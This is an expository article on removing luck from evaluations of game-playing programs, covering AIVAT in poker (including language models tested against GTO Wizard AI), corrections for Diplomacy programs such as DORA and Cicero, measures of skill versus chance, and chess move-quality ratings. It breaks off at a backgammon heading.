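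The human in this hand never saw the program's queen, and would have played the same way if the program had held a jack or a king. One hand therefore provides evidence about several. With a king in the human's hand and a jack on the table, the program could have held the other jack, either queen or the other king. Here is what would have happened with each:

| Program's card | Number of such cards | Chance of calling | Result after calling |
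| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 1 | 100% | +5 chips |
| Queen | 2 | 50% | −5 |
| King | 1 | 100% | 0 |

AIVAT replaces the actual loss of five chips with the average result over these cards, weighted by how likely the program was to call with each. The average is (5 − 5 + 0)/3 = 0.

The human's policy isn't needed for this, because the human's probabilities are the same for every card in the table and cancel out.

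AIVAT then works backwards through the hand and corrects each random event, always averaging over the cards that the program might have held:

| Event | Average before | Value after | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program calls | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| The shared card is a jack | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| The human gets a king | +0.40 | −0.80 | +1.20 |

The −0.25 in the first row is an average of two values. In this position, the program calls three-quarters of the time, for an average result of 0, and folds a quarter of the time, for −1. The final estimate is

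0 − 0.25 − 0.55 + 1.20 = +0.4 chips.

This is exactly the program's expected result. If the human plays as the value function assumes, every hand gives +0.4, whatever the cards, and a single hand is enough to measure the program's strength. Real opponents play differently, so the estimates vary, and their average shows how well the program does against those opponents.

MIVAT counts the jack as bad luck because the program actually held a queen, and a second queen would have given it a winning pair. AIVAT counts the jack as good luck because its calculation includes all the cards the program might have held. For those cards as a group, the worst outcome would have been a king, which would have given the human a pair.

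### Why the value function can't tilt the average

The general formula for AIVAT is *B* + Σ*k*. The base value is

*B* = Σ π(*z*)*v*(*z*) / Σ π(*z*).

Here *z* runs over the endings that differ from the real one only in the program's private cards, *v*(*z*) is the program's result in each, and π(*z*) is the probability of reaching it as far as this depends on chance and the program's policy. The correction for each random event is

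*k* = Σ π(*ha*)*u*(*ha*) / Σ π(*h*) − Σ π(*hc*)*u*(*hc*) / Σ π(*hc*).

In this formula, *h* runs over the positions the human can't tell apart, *a* runs over the events that could have happened next, and *c* is the one that did. The part before the minus sign is the average value before the event, and the rest is the value after the event.

The event *c* happens with probability Σπ(*hc*)/Σπ(*h*). If we multiply the value after each possible event by that event's probability and add the results, we get the average value before the event. So *k* averages zero even if *u* is inaccurate.

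The average stays correct even if the value function is terrible. Suppose it estimates that the program's call is worth +10 and a fold is worth −10. The average estimate before the decision is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. The correction is then −5 after a call and +15 after a fold, so the hand counts as −5 or +14 instead of 0 or −1. These adjusted results are far noisier, but their average is still the correct 0.75 × (−5) + 0.25 × 14 = −0.25.

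Evaluators can therefore use the program's own value function without favouring the program, and players can't raise their expected corrected score just by choosing plays that the value function rates highly. But the evaluator must know the exact probabilities of the events, including the policy of any player whose choices AIVAT corrects, and must choose the value function without looking at what happened.

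### How many hands this saves

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em in which a weak program played a copy of itself. The last column is calculated from their standard deviations.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed for the same precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw result | 13.0 big blinds | 100% |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 8.0 | 38% |
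| AIVAT | 4.0 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth of the hands gave the same precision. It did almost as well when the weak program played a much stronger one. The value function in these tests came from a heavily simplified version of the game and couldn't distinguish most combinations of cards, so a better one should reduce the number of hands further.

In Leduc hold'em, where nearly exact values could be calculated, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when two copies of the same program played each other. It removed only 75% when one of the players called and raised at random, because the value function was based on sensible play from both sides. Giving AIVAT the random player's policy as well made the estimates slightly noisier, so more information doesn't always help when the value function fits the players badly.

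The DeepStack matches tested AIVAT on games against people. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and together they played 44,852. DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb per hand before the AIVAT correction and 486 ± 40 after it, with 95% margins. The ratio of the margins implies that, with AIVAT, about one-thirtieth as many hands are needed for the same precision.

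AIVAT subtracted the luck of the cards well because it had a much better value function. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that the function's estimates came from the calculations DeepStack made during play to choose its actions.

The overall result barely changed, but the results against individual players changed a lot. Here are the results for five of the eleven players who finished all 3,000 hands. Positive numbers mean that DeepStack won, and the margins are again 95%.

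| Player | Raw result (mbb per hand) | AIVAT result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | +70 ± 119 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | +411 ± 138 |
| Kaishi Sun | +5 ± 729 | +363 ± 116 |
| Phil Laak | +774 ± 677 | +212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | +2,144 ± 1,019 | +1,009 ± 184 |

Sturc won half a big blind per hand against DeepStack, ten times what a professional hopes to win, but most or all of that was luck. DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against four of the eleven players before the correction for luck, and against all but Sturc after it.

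The organisers also used AIVAT to award the prizes, so Sturc came first because of his corrected score, not the chips he won. Only the top three finishers received money, which gave players who were far behind little reason to continue, and 22 of the 33 stopped early. The eleven who finished lost by 394 mbb on average, somewhat less than the whole group's 486. The overall figure therefore partly measures how DeepStack did against people who didn't finish.

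### Pluribus against five professionals

AIVAT made the most difference in the test of Pluribus, the six-player poker program. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe 10,000 hands that Pluribus played over 12 days, each against five professionals from a group of 13, all of whom had won over $1 million at poker. The professionals played under fixed aliases, so they could study each opponent's habits, and shared $50,000 according to their results.

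Pluribus lost an average of 70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT adjusted for luck, the result was a gain of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25, and Brown and Sandholm concluded that Pluribus was stronger than its opponents.

AIVAT's correction turned a loss into a win, but a change of this size isn't surprising. If the luck that AIVAT removed was unrelated to the noise that remained, the correction had a standard error of √(88² − 25²), or about 84 mbb, so the change of 118 mbb was 1.4 standard errors. The raw result wasn't good evidence that Pluribus was losing, since it was less than one standard error below zero.

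The corrected result is less decisive than "superhuman" suggests, with a 95% interval from −1 to +97 mbb. Brown and Sandholm report a *p*-value of 0.028, but they used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. The two-sided value is about 0.055. Without the correction, reaching the same standard error of 25 mbb would have taken about 124,000 hands, or five months at the same pace.

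AIVAT couldn't be applied to the individual humans, because nobody knows a human's exact policy. Together, the five humans at the table lost what Pluribus won, an average of about 10 mbb each per hand, but the individual results were too noisy to show who was winning. The test therefore compares Pluribus with the group's average and can't rule out that one of the 13 humans was better than Pluribus.

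In a separate test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won by 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. This estimate is more precise than the one from the main test, which had the same total number of hands, probably in part because AIVAT could correct for the choices of five players instead of one. Pluribus beat Elias by 40 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson by 25, with a standard error of 20. The result against Ferguson isn't significant even in a one-sided test.

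### A value function fitted to the results

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds only if the value function doesn't depend on which cards came up. In the Leduc hand, suppose an evaluator sees the jack dealt and then declares that a jack is worth −100 chips to the program and any other card is worth 0. The average value before the card was dealt was −50, so the correction adds 50 chips to the program's score. If the evaluator had fixed these values in advance, the correction would have subtracted 50 chips just as often, when a queen or king came up, but choosing them afterwards guarantees the gain.

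In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) let a computer freely adjust the value assigned to every position in the published Pluribus hands after the results were known. Pluribus's policy isn't public, so they corrected only for the cards, which reduces AIVAT to MIVAT.

First they told the computer to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, a goal similar to one White and Bowling had recommended for fitting value functions. According to the corrected results, all 14 players, including Pluribus, won by more than 2,000 mbb per hand, most with standard errors below 70. This is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss.

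Then they fitted value functions directly for statistical significance. For each player, they fitted one to show that the player had won and another to show that the same player had lost in the same hands. They succeeded in all 28 cases, with every *p*-value below 10⁻⁶³. Pluribus appeared to win by 93 standard errors with one function and to lose by 95 with the other.

These value functions are extreme because they have a separate number for every position. A function with a few parameters can fit much less of the luck in the data, but it can still fit some. Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators must choose the value function before they see the data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and say that the original Pluribus result was correct.

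But readers can't tell from a *p*-value whether the rule was followed. An evaluator could publish the value function before the match, or fit it on one set of hands and use it only to correct others. Kim and Sandholm took the second approach in the rest of their work, dividing the 10,000 hands into ten parts and correcting each part with a value function fitted to the other nine.

### Giving uncertain corrections less weight

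A value function is usually more reliable in some positions than in others. For example, it may have learned from thousands of small pots and very few large ones. The ordinary average gives every corrected hand the same weight, even when the correction is little more than a guess.

Kim and Sandholm used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both the value of a position and its uncertainty. They used these uncertainties to calculate a variance for each hand's corrected result, then weighted the hand by one divided by this variance. If the estimates are independent and unbiased, this gives the most precise weighted average.

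They also tried simpler models, including one called Bayesian ridge regression. Here are their estimates of Pluribus's result, in mbb per hand:

| Method | Weighting | Result | Standard error | Estimated bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw result | Equal | −70 | 88 | – |
| White and Bowling's MIVAT | Equal | −98 | 85 | – |
| MIVAT with Gaussian process | Equal | −25 | 99 | – |
| MIVAT with Gaussian process | By certainty | −22 | 75 | 3 |
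| MIVAT with Bayesian ridge | Equal | −80 | 83 | – |
| MIVAT with Bayesian ridge | By certainty | 0 | 74 | 80 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's policy | Equal | +48 | 25 | – |

Weighting reduced the Gaussian process's standard error from 99 to 75, which Kim and Sandholm report as needing 43% fewer hands. That comparison is with the equal-weight version, which was noisier than no correction. Compared with the raw results, the weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands.

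Weighting can also bias the result. Suppose a program tends to win small pots and lose large ones, and the value function's estimates are less certain for large pots. The weighted average then gives the losses less weight than the wins, and the program looks better than it is. In a large sample, the bias is approximately the covariance between the weights and the corrected results, divided by the average weight.

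The estimated bias is only 3 mbb for the Gaussian process but 80 for Bayesian ridge regression, which is more than the lead that AIVAT found for Pluribus. A third model gave almost the same figures as Bayesian ridge. Kim and Sandholm argue that all three models should be unbiased in theory, because they assume that a value and its uncertainty are unrelated. The estimates of about 80 suggest that this can't be relied on with real hands. They also argue that a player would find it very hard to exploit the weighting on purpose, which is probably true, but bias can also arise unintentionally.

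An evaluator who uses this weighting should also report the equally weighted result and treat a large gap between the two as a warning. Knowing the program's policy helps much more: it brought the standard error down to 25, while no method without it got below 74.

### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

AIVAT has also made it practical to test slow and expensive language models. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test run by GTO Wizard, which makes software for studying poker. Each model plays 5,000 heads-up hands against the company's program, GTO Wizard AI. It had beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands.

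The models received a text description of each position and had no outside tools. AIVAT needs the policy of only one player, and here it used GTO Wizard AI's. These are some of the results from March 2026, in mbb per hand:

| Player | Raw result | AIVAT result | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −263 | −160 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +291 | −178 | 37 |
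| Claude Opus 4.6 | +209 | −204 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −125 | −223 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −304 | −308 | 23 |
| A program that always folds if it can | −631 | −646 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | −1,731 | −1,362 | 131 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips, but these raw scores could mislead a reader into thinking the models can beat one of the world's strongest poker programs. If raw results were as noisy as in the DeepStack matches, the standard error after 5,000 hands would be roughly 340 mbb, so GPT-5.4's +291 would be less than one standard error above zero. Its corrected result is almost five standard errors below zero.

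Provost and colleagues publish each correction in parts, which show where GPT-5.4's luck came from. Averaging over the private cards GTO Wizard AI might have held reduces the +291 mbb to +55. The cards GPT-5.4 received and the shared cards were worth another 96 mbb of luck. GTO Wizard AI's random choices, which MIVAT would have missed, were worth more, at 138 mbb. Subtracting both leaves −178.

GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. Provost and colleagues estimate that the AIVAT correction cuts the number of hands needed tenfold, so the same precision without it would have cost about $19,000 for this model.

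The first four models in the table are still too close to rank. GPT-5.3 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 62 mbb, with a standard error of 59. The main results table in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* gives a margin of one standard error for some models and about two for others, so the margins can't be compared directly across models. The figures here come from the detailed table in its appendix, which gives one standard error throughout.

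Later results on the same benchmark are better. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) report that GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb per hand with a basic prompt and 57 when a program gave it expert advice and a short list of sensible actions for each position. The standard errors were 25 and 21, so the improvement of 75 mbb is 2.3 times its standard error. The expert rules without a language model also lost 132. Claude Opus 4.7's improvement of 83 mbb had a standard error of 70, so it is weak evidence by itself.

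These scores measure only how much a model loses to one opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock will break even against the equilibrium policy, but anyone who noticed the habit could win every time. Provost and colleagues found a similar habit in GPT-5.3. Before the shared cards were dealt, it re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have folded to those re-raises. Removing the luck from these results can't show how much a model would lose to an opponent who exploits such habits.

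## Subtracting luck in a game without dice

AIVAT works well in poker because the cards cause much of the noise and everyone knows their probabilities. The rules of Diplomacy contain only one chance event, the draw of countries. The rest of the noise comes from the players' choices, and an evaluator can safely subtract it only where the probabilities of those choices were recorded.

### The draw of countries

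Each player has a one-in-seven chance of getting each country, so this correction is easy. Based on the country effects from the Diplodocus tournament, an average player is expected to score 19.7% as France and 10.9% as England, compared with 14.3% overall. The evaluator therefore subtracts 5.4 points from a score as France and adds 3.4 to a score as England. The seven corrections add up to zero, so they can't favour anyone on average, provided the country values come from other games.

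The correction hardly helps, though, because the draw of countries causes only about 1% to 3% of the variance in scores.

Organisers can add a second chance event by ending games at random, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in the Diplodocus tournament. Suppose a game has a 20% chance of ending now, which would give the program a score of 49%, and the program's value function estimates a score of 60% if play continues. The expected score is 0.2 × 49 + 0.8 × 60 = 57.8%. The evaluator therefore adds 8.8 points to the program's score if the game ends and subtracts 2.2 if it continues.

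These corrections cancel out only if the game ends 20% of the time, and it didn't in the first 80 or so games of that tournament. If the real chance in this position was 50%, the corrections would add 3.3 points to the program's score on average. It would be safer to leave those games uncorrected.

### The program's own random orders

Here is one turn of an invented game. A program has an army next to a rival's supply centre. It attacks with probability 0.6 and holds with probability 0.4, while the rival decides whether to defend. The table gives the program's expected final score in each case, as a fraction of the total:

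| | Rival defends | Rival doesn't defend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program attacks | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Program holds | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Average over the program's policy | 0.17 | 0.328 |

The program attacks and the rival defends, which leaves the program with 0.15. Against a defence, its policy averages 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17. The random draw left it 0.02 below that average, so the evaluator adds 0.02 to its final score. If the program had drawn the order to hold instead, the evaluator would have subtracted 0.03. The two corrections average zero, because 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.4 × 0.03.

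The evaluator needs only the orders the rival actually wrote, a value function and the program's policy, which the program must save on every turn. This calculation doesn't use the rival's probabilities.

A bad policy still scores worse after the correction. If this rival defends 60% of the time, attacking is worth 0.25 on average and holding only 0.208, so the program should attack every time. Its policy of attacking 60% of the time and holding 40% averages 0.233, and its corrected results average the same.

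In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues used this method in DORA's two-player matches, France against Austria, with top human players. On every turn, they recorded the probabilities from which DORA drew its orders. Once they saw the human's orders, they calculated

*δ* = value of the orders DORA played − average value over DORA's policy,

with both values based on the human's actual orders. They then subtracted the sum of all the *δ*s from the result of the game, which was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They had committed to this method before they collected the final results.

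| DORA's country | Games | Raw score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 13 | 73% ± 12% | 66% ± 7% |
| Austria | 13 | 100% | about 90% |
| Both | 26 | 87% ± 6% | 78% |

The margins are one standard error, and the 90% is calculated from the other two corrected scores. For France, the standard error fell from 12 points to 7, which would otherwise take about three times as many games. (In informal tests, the method had roughly halved the variance, which is like doubling the number of games.)

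DORA's corrected score as France is lower than its raw score, but it is better evidence that DORA wins more than half its games as France, because it is 2.3 standard errors above 50%, compared with 1.9 for the raw score. France is the harder side and wins only about a third of games between programs of similar strength.

As Austria, DORA won all 13 games, so the usual formula gives a misleading standard error of zero. The corrected figure is 90%, which suggests that some of its random choices in those games were lucky.

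Some luck remains even in the program's own play. DORA calculated its policy partly by random sampling, so it could get different probabilities if it analysed the same position twice. The correction removes the luck in which action DORA drew from its policy, but not the luck in how good a policy it calculated that turn. The remaining luck adds noise to the result but doesn't bias it.

The formula also works in the seven-player no-press game, using the orders of all six opponents, but it would probably remove less of the noise because the program's own draw is likely to cause a smaller share of the variance. In the invented turn, if the rival defends 60% of the time, the program's draw causes 37% of the variance and the rival's choice causes 63%.

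Nobody seems to have published such a correction for seven-player Diplomacy. A search found only one published use in any form of the game, in DORA's two-player matches. Bakhtin and colleagues adjusted the Diplodocus results only through ratings, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives Cicero's unadjusted average.

### What the rival might have done

In the invented turn, the program was also unlucky that the rival defended. Its expected result, averaged over its policy, is 0.17 if the rival defends and 0.328 if not. To correct for this, the evaluator has to know how likely the rival was to defend.

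| Assumed chance of defence | Average value | Correction after a defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.281 | +0.111 |
| 60% | 0.233 | +0.063 |

Raising the assumption from 30% to 60% changes the correction by 0.047, more than twice the correction for the program's own draw. We can't tell from the game record which assumption is right, because this person will probably never face the same position again.

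Suppose the rival chooses action *a* with true probability *p*(*a*), the evaluator assumes *q*(*a*), and the action leaves the program with value *V*(*a*). The average error in the correction is then

Σ (*q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)) *V*(*a*).

If the rival really defends 60% of the time and the evaluator assumes 30%, the program gains an undeserved 4.7 points whenever this situation arises. Three such turns in a game would add 14 points, an average player's entire score. Playing more games doesn't reduce this error.

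A modelled human policy therefore biases the result unless the model's errors are unrelated to how good each choice is for the program, or cancel out. A network that imitates human players probably doesn't meet this condition. In their work on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues point out that people make very bad moves less often than such a network predicts. An evaluator who relied on the network would expect too many blunders, count ordinary competent play as bad luck for the program, and overrate the program.

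The same network can help estimate the values, because inaccurate values don't bias the correction as long as the probabilities are exact. Burch and colleagues describe an early poker method, DIVAT, that assumes a strategy for every player but uses these strategies only to estimate what each position is worth.

A small bias might be acceptable when there are few games. Suppose a model of human play reduces the standard error after 50 games from 4 points to 3, but adds a bias of 2. The typical error is then √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points, slightly less than the uncorrected 4. After 200 games, the standard errors halve to 2 points without the model and 1.5 with it, but the bias is still 2, so the corrected result has a larger typical error of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points.

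Evaluators don't usually know how large the bias is. They could at least test the model on human games it wasn't trained on, to see whether people choose the orders it gives a 30% probability about 30% of the time. They should also publish the uncorrected score.

### Alliances that the program earned

Other players respond partly to how the program has played. Suppose most people in the rival's position would defend 60% of the time, but the program has supported this rival's armies for three years, and the rival trusts it enough to defend only 30% of the time. The program's expected score is then 0.281 instead of 0.233.

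If an evaluator corrects these results with the usual 60%, the program's score falls by 0.047 on average. That is exactly what the program gained by winning the rival's trust, so the evaluator has mistaken skill for luck.

In principle, the evaluator could solve this problem by using the probabilities of this particular rival's choices, given everything the rival has seen the program do. The average would then already include the benefit of the alliance, and the evaluator would subtract only the unpredictable part of the rival's decision. But predicting how one person will react to one history of play is much harder than predicting what people usually do in a position.

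The other players' choices also depend on one another. Two neighbours who have agreed on an attack will both join it or both stay out, so an evaluator can't treat their orders as separate draws. Cicero allowed for this when planning its own moves by sampling 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and giving more weight to combinations whose orders were likely to occur together. An evaluator would need accurate probabilities for these combinations, including those arranged in private.

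### Why negotiation makes the correction harder

The correction for the program's own orders assumes that the rival would have written the same orders whichever ones the program drew. This is true on any single turn of a no-press game, because players submit their orders simultaneously. But in full-press Diplomacy, a program may reveal its plans before anyone writes orders.

Cicero based its messages on the orders it intended to play. Meta's team chose this design to make Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible, but knew that the messages might reveal to a victim which territory Cicero was about to attack.

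Suppose the program in the invented turn draws its plan first and then negotiates. When it plans to attack, its messages make the rival suspicious, and the rival defends 80% of the time. When it plans to hold, the rival defends only 30% of the time. The rival still defends 60% of the time overall, but the program's average falls to 0.206 because the rival defends more often when the program attacks.

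The simple correction raises this average back to 0.233, which is what the program would score if the rival had learned nothing from its messages. The corrected average therefore doesn't show how much the program loses by giving away its plan.

To avoid this, the evaluator has to value each plan when the program draws it, before anyone reacts. The plan to attack is worth 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.200, and the plan to hold is worth 0.214, so the correction for drawing the attack is only about +0.006 instead of +0.02. But these values depend on how the coming conversation will affect the rival, and Cicero's value function didn't account for messages.

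Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of a turn it played the latest version. Given its predictions about the other players, it chose the orders with the highest calculated score rather than drawing them at random, so the simple correction would always be zero. Cicero's randomness came earlier, in the sampling behind its predictions and in the wording of its messages.

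An evaluator could try to correct for the messages instead. Each time the program writes a message, it would also draw several alternatives in the same way without sending them. The correction would be the average value of the alternatives minus the value of the sent message. The correction would average zero, but it would reduce noise only if the value estimates were reasonably accurate.

One of Cicero's filters roughly estimated how each candidate message would change the expected score from Cicero's planned orders, and rejected messages that lowered it. When Meta's team tested the filter in 127 situations, experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62% of the time. That is better than chance, but the estimates are probably not good enough to remove much luck from the results.

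A program could also finish negotiating before it drew its orders, which would make the simple correction valid again. But it could then no longer reliably tell its allies what it was going to do, which would make it worse at Diplomacy.

### Measuring skill and chance across games

Some researchers have tried to measure how much of a whole game is skill and how much is luck, partly for legal reasons. In Germany, for example, a game's classification as one of skill or chance determines whether people may play it for money.

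Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler compared chess, poker and the card game skat, using more than four million online games. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) explains how they calculated Elo-style ratings for each game's players and measured how far apart the ratings were. If a game is mostly luck, good players don't win much more often than bad ones, so the ratings stay close together.

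To see what a half-luck game would look like, they replaced every second chess result with a coin toss.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Chess | over 170 |
| Chess with every second result a coin toss | 45 |
| Poker and skat | at most 30 |

Poker and skat both scored below 45, so the researchers concluded that both games are more than half luck. The better player is still likely to come out ahead in the long run. After about 100 games, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has roughly a 75% chance of having won more of them.

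The spread of ratings also depends on who is playing. Lambrecht applied the same method to different forms of online poker and found that ratings are closer together at higher stakes. The stakes don't change how the cards are dealt, so players at expensive tables are probably more alike in skill. By this measure, Diplomacy would look like a game of luck if only experts played in the league.

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, tried to separate luck from the range of skill among the players. In their model, a player's chance of winning is

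*α*/2 + (1 − *α*)/(1 + e^(−*βs*)),

where *s* is the player's lead in skill. The luck parameter *α* is the share of games that a coin toss decides. The "depth" *β* is the number of skill levels between a typical pair of competitors, where a player one level higher wins 73% of the time.

Online chess had a depth of 1.17, less than international football at 1.73. Jerdee and Newman suggest that sports and games have low depths because organisers and players prefer even matches. They found little evidence of luck in any of the six sports and games they studied, although Scrabble players draw their tiles at random. When most matches are close, frequent upsets could come from either a lot of luck or a small range of skill, and we can't tell which from the results.

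*Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues, 2024) measures skill mainly by how much players improve with experience. Chess scored highest and the card game Teen Patti lowest, with rummy and ludo in between. The data for every game except chess came from the online gaming industry, which has a financial interest in the results. The measure also doesn't suit AI evaluation, because a program that stays fixed during a test can't improve, however skilled it is.

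Computer simulations can measure the effect of chance more directly. In *Seeding for Success*, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) fixed all the shuffles and dice rolls of a game in advance, then had copies of the same program play it 1,000 times. They repeated this for 200 different sets of shuffles and rolls, and compared how often the first player won with each set.

In Connect Four, which has no chance events, the middle 95% of these win rates were within 6 percentage points of one another, about what sampling noise would produce. The same range was 27 points wide in the card game Dominion and 99 in poker. The poker range was so wide partly because players started with only five big blinds, so a game often lasted a single hand.

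Goodman and colleagues also varied how much time the programs had for each move. In most of the games, the shuffles and dice mattered more when the programs were stronger, because strong players win with good cards that weak players would waste. So the effect of chance depends on the players as well as the rules, even in a simulation.

They also estimated the benefit of replaying the same shuffles with the players' seats swapped. In poker, this reduced the 95% margin on a win rate over 1,000 games from 6.2 points to 3.5, but in the ten other games they analysed, the reduction was less than one point. Rotating the countries in Diplomacy would probably help as little.

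A method that counts only chance events in the rules would make Diplomacy look like a game of almost pure skill, because it ignores the luck in the players' own random choices.

How much of the variation in results comes from skill also depends on how many games people play. Suppose Diplomacy players' true expected scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each player's scores have a standard deviation of 22 points from game to game. Differences in skill then explain only 25/(25 + 484), or about 5%, of the variance in single-game scores. If each person plays 50 games, differences in skill explain about 72% of the variance in the players' average scores.

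## Grading individual decisions

A game produces only one number per player, even after a correction for luck. An evaluator can instead ignore the result and grade each decision by how much value it gave up compared with the best available action.

### Average loss

If a player makes *T* decisions and *V* is the value of an action to that player, then

average loss = (1/*T*) Σ (*V*(best action) − *V*(action played)).

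A chess player who finds the best move twice and then plays a move that is 0.3 pawns worse than the best one has an average loss of 0.1 pawns per move. A perfect player's average loss is zero.

In a two-player zero-sum game with exact values, these losses also give a player's expected result, which is the value of the starting position minus the player's total loss plus the opponent's.

One game contains many decisions. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) estimates that a chess professional who plays 50 games in a year makes about 1,500 important decisions. A backgammon game lasts about 50 to 60 turns, according to *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025). A Diplomacy game that stops after 1908 has 16 movement turns, plus retreats and builds.

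The difficulty is finding a trustworthy *V*. Chess and backgammon programs are now much stronger than any human, so their estimates are a reasonable substitute for the truth. Nobody has an equally reliable source of estimates for Diplomacy.

### Chess ratings from moves

*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes how Guid and Bratko compared world champions who had never met. In 2006, they used the program Crafty to grade the champions' moves in title matches. ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates* summarises a later version of the method, which grades moves from move 12 onwards. The engine evaluates its own best move and the player's move at the same search depth, and the player's score is the average difference between the two evaluations.

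This average depends on the positions as well as the player. Guid and Bratko adjusted for style, because calm positional players get into fewer situations where they could make a gross error. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that human error rates in balanced Go positions rise steadily through the late middlegame, so a player whose games end early will look more accurate.

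Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the values of all the reasonable moves in a position, since missing the only good move is different from choosing the second best of five nearly equal ones. In their model, the probability of choosing move *i* is

*p*ᵢ = *p*₀^(1/*y*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ = e^(−(*δ*ᵢ/*s*)^*c*).

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, and *δ*ᵢ is how much worse move *i* is than the best move. The parameter *s* measures how well the player notices small differences, and *c* measures how consistently the player avoids bad moves.

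People make bigger errors when one side is well ahead, so Regan and Haworth rescaled the differences. A drop of one pawn counts as 0.69 from a level position but only 0.29 from three pawns ahead.

To rate a player, Regan fits *s* and *c* to the player's moves, then calculates the average loss that someone with those parameters would have on a fixed set of positions from world championship events. Using the same positions for everyone removes some of the effect of style. Games by players with known Elo ratings link the loss to the rating scale:

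| Elo rating | Average loss per move (rescaled pawns) |
| --- | --- |
| 2700 | 0.0572 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 |

A straight line through these points gives

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average loss.

A master (rated 2200) and one of the world's best players (rated 2700) differ by about 0.03 pawns per move, or roughly one pawn over a 30-move game.

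The method works well on large samples. Over 51,962 moves from the strongest tournaments, Regan's formula gives a rating of 2742, close to the players' official average of 2760. Its estimates are much less reliable on small samples. For the 844 moves played at a 2006 event in Hoogeveen, the estimate was 245 points below the official average.

### Why 1,500 moves can be worth less than 50 results

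In chess, 1,500 graded moves can give a less precise rating than 50 game results. Regan's estimate for a 2001 tournament in Dortmund used 1,593 moves and has a 95% margin of about 115 rating points. If a player had 50 results against equally strong opponents with known ratings, and a third of the games were drawn, the margin would be about 80 points.

A single move is weak evidence of skill. In a position with only two reasonable moves, one of them a tenth of a pawn better, a 2700 player would choose the better move 69% of the time and a 2200 player 65%, according to Regan's fitted parameters. A game result combines the effects of many such choices, including the rare large errors that decide games.

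Decisions within a game are not independent. A player who misjudges a position on move 20 may follow the same bad plan until move 30, and a tired player may make several mistakes in a row. Regan and Haworth acknowledge that real moves often belong to a plan, but their model treats each move as independent.

Early tests suggested that the calculated margins were too narrow, so Regan multiplied them by 1.4. The 115 points include this adjustment, which widens the margins about as much as halving the number of moves would. If dependence within games were the only cause, a correlation of 0.03 between moves of the same 30-move game would be enough to explain the extra width.

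The 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov shows how much a run of similar games can affect a rating estimate. Regan's estimate for the two players together is 2588 in games 1 to 9, 3002 in games 10 to 29 and 2771 in the rest. Each player had about 21 graded moves per game in games 10 to 29, compared with 33 in the first nine. The players may have improved, but short games also leave less room for mistakes, and the fixed set of positions may not fully correct for this.

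Grading moves in chess is therefore useful mainly because the evaluator doesn't need to know how strong the opponents were and can see where a player went wrong. Any gain in precision is a smaller advantage.

The engine that grades the moves also has to be strong enough. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3 at a search depth where they estimated its rating at 2650 to 2700, about as strong as the best players in their main data set. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* warns that an apparent error of 0.01 pawns may be the engine's mistake rather than the player's. Later researchers could use stronger engines. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* reports that Jean-Marc Alliot graded 26,000 games by world champions with Stockfish on a supercomputer, and used the errors to predict the results of matches between any two champions.

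### Backgammon error rates

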